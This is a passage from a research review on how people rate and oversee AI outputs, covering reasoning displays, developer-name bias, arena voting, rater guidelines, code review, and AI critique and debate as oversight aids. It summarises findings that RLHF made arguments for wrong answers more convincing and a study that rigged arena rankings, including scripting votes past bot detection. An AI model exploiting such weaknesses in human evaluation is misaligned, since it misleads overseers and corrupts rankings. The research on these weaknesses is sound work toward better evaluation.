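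Participants' trust in the model to make similar judgements correlated more strongly with agreeing with its verdict (0.82) than with reporting an error (−0.45). Most people already have views on moral questions, so they can compare the verdict with their own opinion without studying the reasoning. They can also reasonably expect a model that agrees with them now to agree with them next time. Part of the difference may come from how these were measured, because participants rated agreement and trust one after the other on similar seven-point scales, but could only answer yes or no about errors.

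Bad reasoning reduced trust when people noticed it. When the reasoning contained a planted error, people who reported an error rated their trust in the model at 1.99 out of 7 on average. Those who didn't report one rated it at 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Park and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that agreement makes people less attentive. People who disliked a verdict may have looked harder for mistakes.

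In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a statement of confidence could matter about as much as a flaw in the reasoning. They gave 68 people answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the West Coast. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% when the reasoning ended with a statement of certainty and 84% when it ended with one of uncertainty. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or at the click of a button made no significant difference.

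The 86% doesn't necessarily mean that people were gullible. In the paper's example, the flawed reasoning puts Miami in California but still correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. Someone who knows where Miami is should accept that answer and distrust the reasoning.

### Does the layout matter?

If people miss errors because reasoning is long and poorly organized, a better layout might help. Lim and colleagues compared six ways of laying out GPT-5's reasoning on problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. Each of 50 participants judged six solutions to the same problem, some with a planted error. Afterwards, they chose the layout that had made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning.

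| Layout | Noticed the error | Located it, if they picked a step | False alarms on sound reasoning | Votes for most confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96.2% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 2 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 91.7% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 93.5% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 2 |
| A plan, then its execution | 95.8% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 16 |
| A series of smaller questions | 92.3% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 15 |
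| A general template, then its application | 96.3% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 6 |

Almost everyone noticed the errors in every layout. The task may have made this easy, because people who see six solutions to one problem can spot the one that differs. Those counted as noticing also include people who said they could not determine where an error was. The layouts differed much more in how well people located the error. People did best with plain text and poorly with the plan, which got the most votes for confidence.

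Lim and colleagues also stress that the layouts people preferred produced more false alarms, but they base this on very few verdicts. Plain text had 2 false alarms out of 26, and the series of smaller questions had 5 out of 24. They logged how long people took on each item but did not report the times.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did report times in an earlier experiment, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They asked 125 undergraduates to check solutions to school mathematics problems, with each student using one layout, and the students given plain text took the longest.

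| Layout | Correct verdicts | Located the wrong step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps, one at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The differences in time between pairs of layouts could be due to chance. Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% on the verdicts, more than any of the four groups did. The figures for locating the wrong step are better evidence than the verdicts, because students could not have reached them by always giving the same answer.

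The two experiments conflict less than their rankings suggest. Zhou and colleagues changed only how the reasoning was displayed, and their plain text was written in paragraphs. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 reason in different ways, which also changed the content, and their plain text was written in numbered steps. Both results would make sense if people find errors more easily in short, separate steps. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write steps that each contain everything needed to check them. Users found this format more useful and easier to use, but given the votes for the plan in Lim and colleagues' experiment, such opinions should not be treated as proof of better checking.

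A study can miss any benefit of showing the model's reasoning if its problems are easy. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested two visualizations of reasoning on 18 people, who judged the answers correctly 89% to 94% of the time in every condition, including with raw text.

### When is the extra material evidence?

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways to stop people accepting wrong AI output: getting them to consider the evidence for themselves, and helping them understand the system and how reliable it is. Raters can use reasoning text in both ways. They might check a multiplication in step three and learn something about the answer. They might also see eight orderly steps and conclude that the model is competent, but then they are relying on a cue, much as they might rely on a developer's name.

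That cue is informative only if wrong answers tend to come with worse-looking reasoning. In the false-trust experiment, this tendency was slight, and training on human approval could weaken it. In the disputed reading experiment, where raters saw what was effectively a one-sided explanation, RLHF made the arguments for wrong answers more convincing.

Statements of uncertainty have the same limitation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that explaining uncertainty may reduce overreliance. This could work if models expressed more doubt when they were more likely to be wrong. Sun, Wei and colleagues added expressions of certainty and uncertainty equally often to sound and flawed reasoning, so the expressions did not indicate whether the reasoning was sound, but people still responded to them.

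For the SUV answer, a one-sided explanation might subtract one figure in the table from the other and conclude that the second car holds more. Every step would follow, and a rater who checked the subtraction would find it correct. A two-sided explanation might add that the first car's figure looks low for its size and may have been measured with the seats up. A rater with the manufacturer's specification could check this in a minute. Without it, they would have to decide which side sounded stronger, even though a model can also write a plausible objection to a right answer. Participants in the false-trust experiment could not look anything up, and they accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers even after reading both sides.

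## What makes ratings depend less on cues?

### Hiding the name

Hiding the developer's name until after the vote takes almost no effort, and Arena already does it. When two answers are labeled only "A" and "B", a flattering description like those Morabito and colleagues showed their participants can't favor either one. But a voter may still recognize a developer's model by its style.

Some AI models can tell which developer's model wrote a text almost perfectly. For *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five AI models to name the source of each text without a list of candidates. Three of the five named the right developer for about 98% or more of the texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Their explanations included habits that a person could learn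 to spot. GPT models hedged their claims and left out the Oxford comma, Claude put spaces around its dashes, and Gemini piled up adjectives and clichés. Naming the exact model was much harder. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate of the five, did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

A developer's reputation can influence a vote even if the voter can't tell which version of its model wrote the answer. Voters can also mistake one developer's model for another's. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, and a voter who made the same mistake would judge Kimi by Claude's reputation.

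There is much less evidence on people, and it is older. In *M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024), doctoral students and postdocs in language processing saw five labeled examples and then said which of four sources had written each text. They were right 21% of the time, and the best of the four groups was right 27% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and each group judged only about 40 texts, so these results can't be distinguished from chance. But the models were early ones, such as the original ChatGPT, and five examples are far less practice than someone gets from talking to Claude every day. There seems to be no similar test of how well regular users recognize current chatbots' writing.

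An arena could test whether voters recognize the developers by asking them, after they vote but before it reveals the names, who they think wrote each answer. It would have to account for voters who name their favorite developer as the author of whichever answer they preferred. Even partial recognition would affect the results. In the earlier illustration, the more respected name won 69% of votes on text that was hard to judge. If voters recognized the developers in three out of ten comparisons and split evenly in the rest, that developer would still win about 56% of votes.

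Style might also attract votes even when raters don't recognize the developer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, AI judges favored their own model's answers even with the names hidden, which suggests they preferred a familiar way of writing. People who are used to one chatbot might do the same.

Anonymity does not stop a developer who wants to cheat. Zhao and colleagues showed that someone with access to a model's word probabilities can tell whether an answer probably came from it. Their test recognized 91% to 100% of three models' answers and wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of other models' answers to them. When they changed 10% of the votes to favor one of these models, it rose by at least four places in the ranking. They also used a program to get 100 votes past the live site's bot detection, voting "tie" every time to avoid doing damage.

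### Correcting the ranking afterwards

Style control adjusts the scores calculated from votes and leaves the votes unchanged, so it needs nothing more from voters and can be applied to votes cast years ago. But it works only on features that someone has counted. It can adjust for the number of cells in the SUV table, which a program can count, but not for errors that voters overlooked.

Even if the adjustment removed all the credit that answer B's developer gets for using tables, the vote for the wrong SUV would still be in the data. The ranking would be fairer to developers whose models write plain sentences, but a reward model trained on the original votes would still be trained on that mistaken vote.

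### Criteria and written reasons

Other remedies try to change how votes are collected. In an unusually thorough example, *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI models played a character in an everyday scene, such as two former colleagues meeting in a café after one of them has become much more successful. Each model wrote an analysis of what the characters felt and wanted, followed by what its character would say or do. Paid raters then chose the better output, or marked both as good or both as poor. The project collected 17,676 votes and spent $132,400 on recruiting and training the raters, or about $7.50 a vote.

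Under the raters' detailed guidelines, an output with a clearly wrong inference about someone's feelings or intentions lost on that point, whatever its other merits. Raters had to list the strengths and weaknesses of both outputs, citing specific content, and could not use vague praise such as "more thorough" or "clearer". Experts reviewed some of each rater's work in every batch and threw out the whole batch if less than 75% of it passed.

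The longer output won only 51.05% of comparisons. In RSI Arena, where visitors voted without any of this, the longer answer won 72%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues credit the short outputs, the detailed criteria and the required reasons, but they did not test them separately. The short outputs may explain a good deal. The instructions limited each character's reply to one to three sentences, and in RSI Arena the longer answer's share fell to 57% when the two answers were close in length. But the outputs also included the written analysis, so they may not have been very short overall.

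One guideline could have had the same effect. It told raters to call a tie if an analysis was correct but added nothing useful, which is close to an instruction not to reward padding. The ban on "more thorough" also removed an easy justification for choosing the longer text. The subject may matter too, since few people would want a long speech from a friend in a café.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving raters the same pairs of answers and randomly assigning who must write reasons and, separately, who gets the guidelines. If the longer answer won 60% of votes without written reasons and 50% with them, a study would need about 390 votes in each group, all from different people, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

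The raters may still have followed some cues despite the figure near 50%. They chose the output labeled B slightly more often than the one labeled A (43.6% against 39.2%). The figure also doesn't show whether they were right, and there is no independent answer key for what to say to a friend. On 152 comparisons, individual raters agreed with a panel of three experts 84% of the time, but the experts were following the same guidelines, so this agreement shows only that the raters applied the guidelines consistently.

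Criteria direct raters' attention but don't give them knowledge they lack. The raters in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* had a list of ten kinds of error to look for and still missed more factual errors in assertive texts. Asking raters to think harder can also fail. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested questions designed to make people examine an AI's plan and draft before accepting them. People who had to consider "what if" questions judged the AI's work most accurately, but those who had to consider the AI's assumptions did worse than people who got no questions. Raters who list an answer's assumptions may feel that they have checked the answer when they have only restated it.

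Written reasons are more useful when they are used to correct the output. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people criticized an AI's description of a video, and the model then used the criticism to write the final description. A vague comment would leave the errors in place, so the critic had to find every mistake and explain how to fix it. A developer could do the same with chatbot answers, although a critic who doesn't know that the SUV figure is wrong can't ask for a correction.

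### Careless votes and honest disagreement

Requiring raters to explain their votes may also discourage them from voting without reading. Zhao and colleagues recommend this partly because careless votes are hard to find afterwards. A website could look for people who often disagree with everyone else, but careful raters also disagree about open questions, as the four students who judged essays on education did. Removing everyone who often disagrees would therefore also remove some of the most thoughtful votes.

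One suggestion is to compare people's overall rankings of models rather than their votes on single answers. Two careful voters may disagree about many single answers and still agree that one model is usually better than another. Someone who clicks at random will have no consistent ranking. This comparison needs many votes from each person, and most visitors to an arena may not cast enough.

People may become less accurate when asked for many votes. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report in *Can Humans Tell?* that people judged news articles less accurately after about 30 in a row. But the study collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, about two each, so very few can have judged 30. They were also judging whether the articles were genuine and who wrote them, which is a different task from rating quality. Raters plausibly get tired, but this study is weak evidence for a limit of 30.

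Paying raters for accuracy can make them try harder, but that may not be enough. In the RLHF experiment on programming, raters could earn much more for right verdicts than for wrong ones and already seemed to be making an effort, yet they still approved many wrong programs.

### Do experts rate better?

Experts and general readers rate differently. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 people from leading American graduate writing programs with 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups read pairs of short passages imitating a well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by AI, without being told which was which. In the first version, the AI models worked from instructions and a few examples. In the second, the researchers had also trained ChatGPT on the author's complete works.

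The table converts the paper's odds ratios into the share of choices that went to the AI passage. The last two rows give agreement as kappa, where 1 is complete agreement.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the instructed AI for writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Chose the instructed AI for likeness to the author | 29% | 51% |
| Chose the specially trained AI for writing quality | 58% | 70% |
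| Chose the specially trained AI for likeness to the author | 74% | 80% |
| Agreement on quality, instructed AI | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agreement on quality, specially trained AI | 0.67 | 0.12 |

A developer comparing the instructed AI with human writers would conclude that the AI wrote better if the raters were general readers, and much worse if they were trained writers. The general readers hardly agreed with one another, but their preference for the AI's writing was too consistent to be due to chance.

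The trained writers may have noticed more than general readers did. They tended to reject passages that an AI detector could easily identify, and clichés explained part of this. General readers didn't mind such passages. But the writers may also have recognized the AI's style, even without being told the source, and rejected the passages for that reason. Special training of the AI removed most of the giveaways, and the detector's success rate fell from 97% to 3%. The writers then preferred the AI's passages, which fits both explanations. They had also written the human passages, although nobody judged their own, so they may have shared a taste that other good readers do not.

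Experts can agree with one another because they share the same mistake. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained researchers and five AI models sort 2,560 messages from teachers into 72 categories. The researchers agreed with one another much more than they agreed with the AI models (0.52 against 0.30, where 1 means identical choices). This gap doesn't by itself show that the AI models did worse, although that would be the usual conclusion.

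Another education specialist then compared pairs of these classifications without knowing who had made them. When the specialist had a preference, it was for the human's classification 51.5% of the time and the AI's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. For several categories, the specialist rejected the interpretation that the three researchers shared and preferred the AI's. The researchers had discussed difficult cases and written a common set of rules before they started, which would have raised their agreement whether or not the rules were good.

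A single specialist can also be wrong, and a second might have agreed with the researchers. The blind comparison is still a better test than measuring how often the AI agrees with the human raters, because the specialist can prefer the AI's answer when the raters are wrong.

Expert raters still need blinding, since the author's name swayed even the economists who reviewed the paper by Smith and Inoua. Experts are most useful when their knowledge lets them check something. For example, the researchers who rated answers in *SciArena* marked them down for citations that didn't support the claim.

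### What evidence do code reviewers want?

Programmers already have a routine for checking work they did not write. When someone proposes a change to a shared program, called a pull request, a colleague reviews it before it goes in. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 programmers in 31 countries how they review changes written by people and changes written by AI.

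When a person wrote the change, the author's track record affected initial trust for 77.9% of reviewers. For AI-written changes, only 32.3% said the AI tool's reputation mattered, while 57.5% mentioned the expertise of the person who had instructed it. The tool's reputation is the closest thing here to a developer's name, so many reviewers seem to think they can learn little about a particular change from the name.

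They also said that they wanted different evidence:

| | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests when the logic is difficult | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Block a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

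Reviewers inspect tests more often but find them less convincing, perhaps because an AI that writes a program often writes its tests too and may overlook the same case in both. Several reviewers complained that AI-written tests were superficial. In the earlier leap-year example, a program that treats 1900 as a leap year would pass every test written by someone who didn't know about the exception. Reviewers who know the rule are more likely to think of 1900 if they work through the cases themselves.

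Programmers may not review code as carefully as they claim in these answers. Rahman, Alam and colleagues summarize three experiments on how reviewers respond when they learn that code came from a machine. The results were mixed. In the largest experiment, by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labeled as written by a human or by AI. The label had no clear effect, but more complex code led them to accept more of the incorrect revisions.

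In a study of 28 people by Tang and colleagues, those who knew that a language model had written the code checked it more in some ways and performed better. In an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they were labeled as machine-made, but the machine was a repair tool that predated language models.

The experiments measured different things. Tang and colleagues asked participants to repair the code, so extra suspicion gave them a reason to run it and a chance to find the fault, whereas Singh and colleagues only asked participants to accept or reject a revision. A warning can make people look harder without showing them where to look, and knowing where to look may be the main difficulty in complex code.

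### Can another AI help?

An AI assistant could point raters to suspicious lines. In early work at OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to code. But the assistant may also be wrong, and it can be just as persuasive when it is wrong.

Whether an assistant helps raters overall depends on how often it is right. An assistant that raises raters' accuracy by 10 points when right and lowers it by 20 when wrong must be right more than two-thirds of the time to do more good than harm. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing court cases. The reviewers caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from the mistakes they missed. But this assistant was more accurate than unassisted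 reviewers on every requirement they had to check. That may not hold for the answers raters most need help with, because those are difficult for AI too.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examined how several kinds of fact-checking help affected raters' accuracy on the statements about which the AI was least confident. Help that included the AI's verdict or explanation tended to improve accuracy when the AI was right and reduce it when the AI was wrong, with no overall gain. Showing raters only the evidence the AI had found worked better. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right and did not clearly change when it was wrong.

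Withholding the AI's answer can also make raters less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), raters who saw the AI's two most likely answers did 17.4 points better than unaided raters when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their 5.3-point gain could have been due to chance. Another group answered smaller questions that made up the task, without seeing the AI's answers. They were less at risk of copying its mistakes, but when the AI was right, they scored about 8 points lower than unaided raters.

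Another approach is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. This gives each model a reason to expose the other's errors. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues later found no consistent benefit when no text was hidden.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the safety of "mirror life". They gave an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in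 half of the sessions and the wrong one in the rest.

| Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved people's answers, but the single adviser did not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports the same pattern for claims about COVID-19, where accuracy rose by 6.9 points after a debate and fell by 1.3 points after a session with one adviser.

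The comparison between debates and a single adviser is less decisive than it looks. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the people who read debates started about 10 points lower, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was about 9 points higher than that of people with a single adviser, but the percentages imply only 80 to 90 people in each group, so a gap of that size could be due to chance. The comparison is also harsh on single advisers, because the one in the experiment was wrong half the time. Most people wouldn't keep using an adviser that unreliable, and a better one might have helped.

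A final accuracy of 58% on questions with two possible answers means that 42% of the answers were still wrong. Debate also doesn't guarantee that the true side will be more persuasive. When similar judges discussed their verdicts in a group, outnumbered judges switched answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In more diverse groups, they switched more often when they were wrong.

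An assistant that gives no verdict can still influence people's ratings through what it mentions. In a tiny trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same detailed AI critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who had each written their own critique, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped the four see the paper's real merits, or just led them all to the same few points.

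For the SUV answer, a good assistant would show the rater the line in the manufacturer's specification that gives the cargo space with the seats folded down. A worse one might show the seats-up figure, which matches the table, so the rater would see a real quotation from the manufacturer that appears to confirm the mistake.
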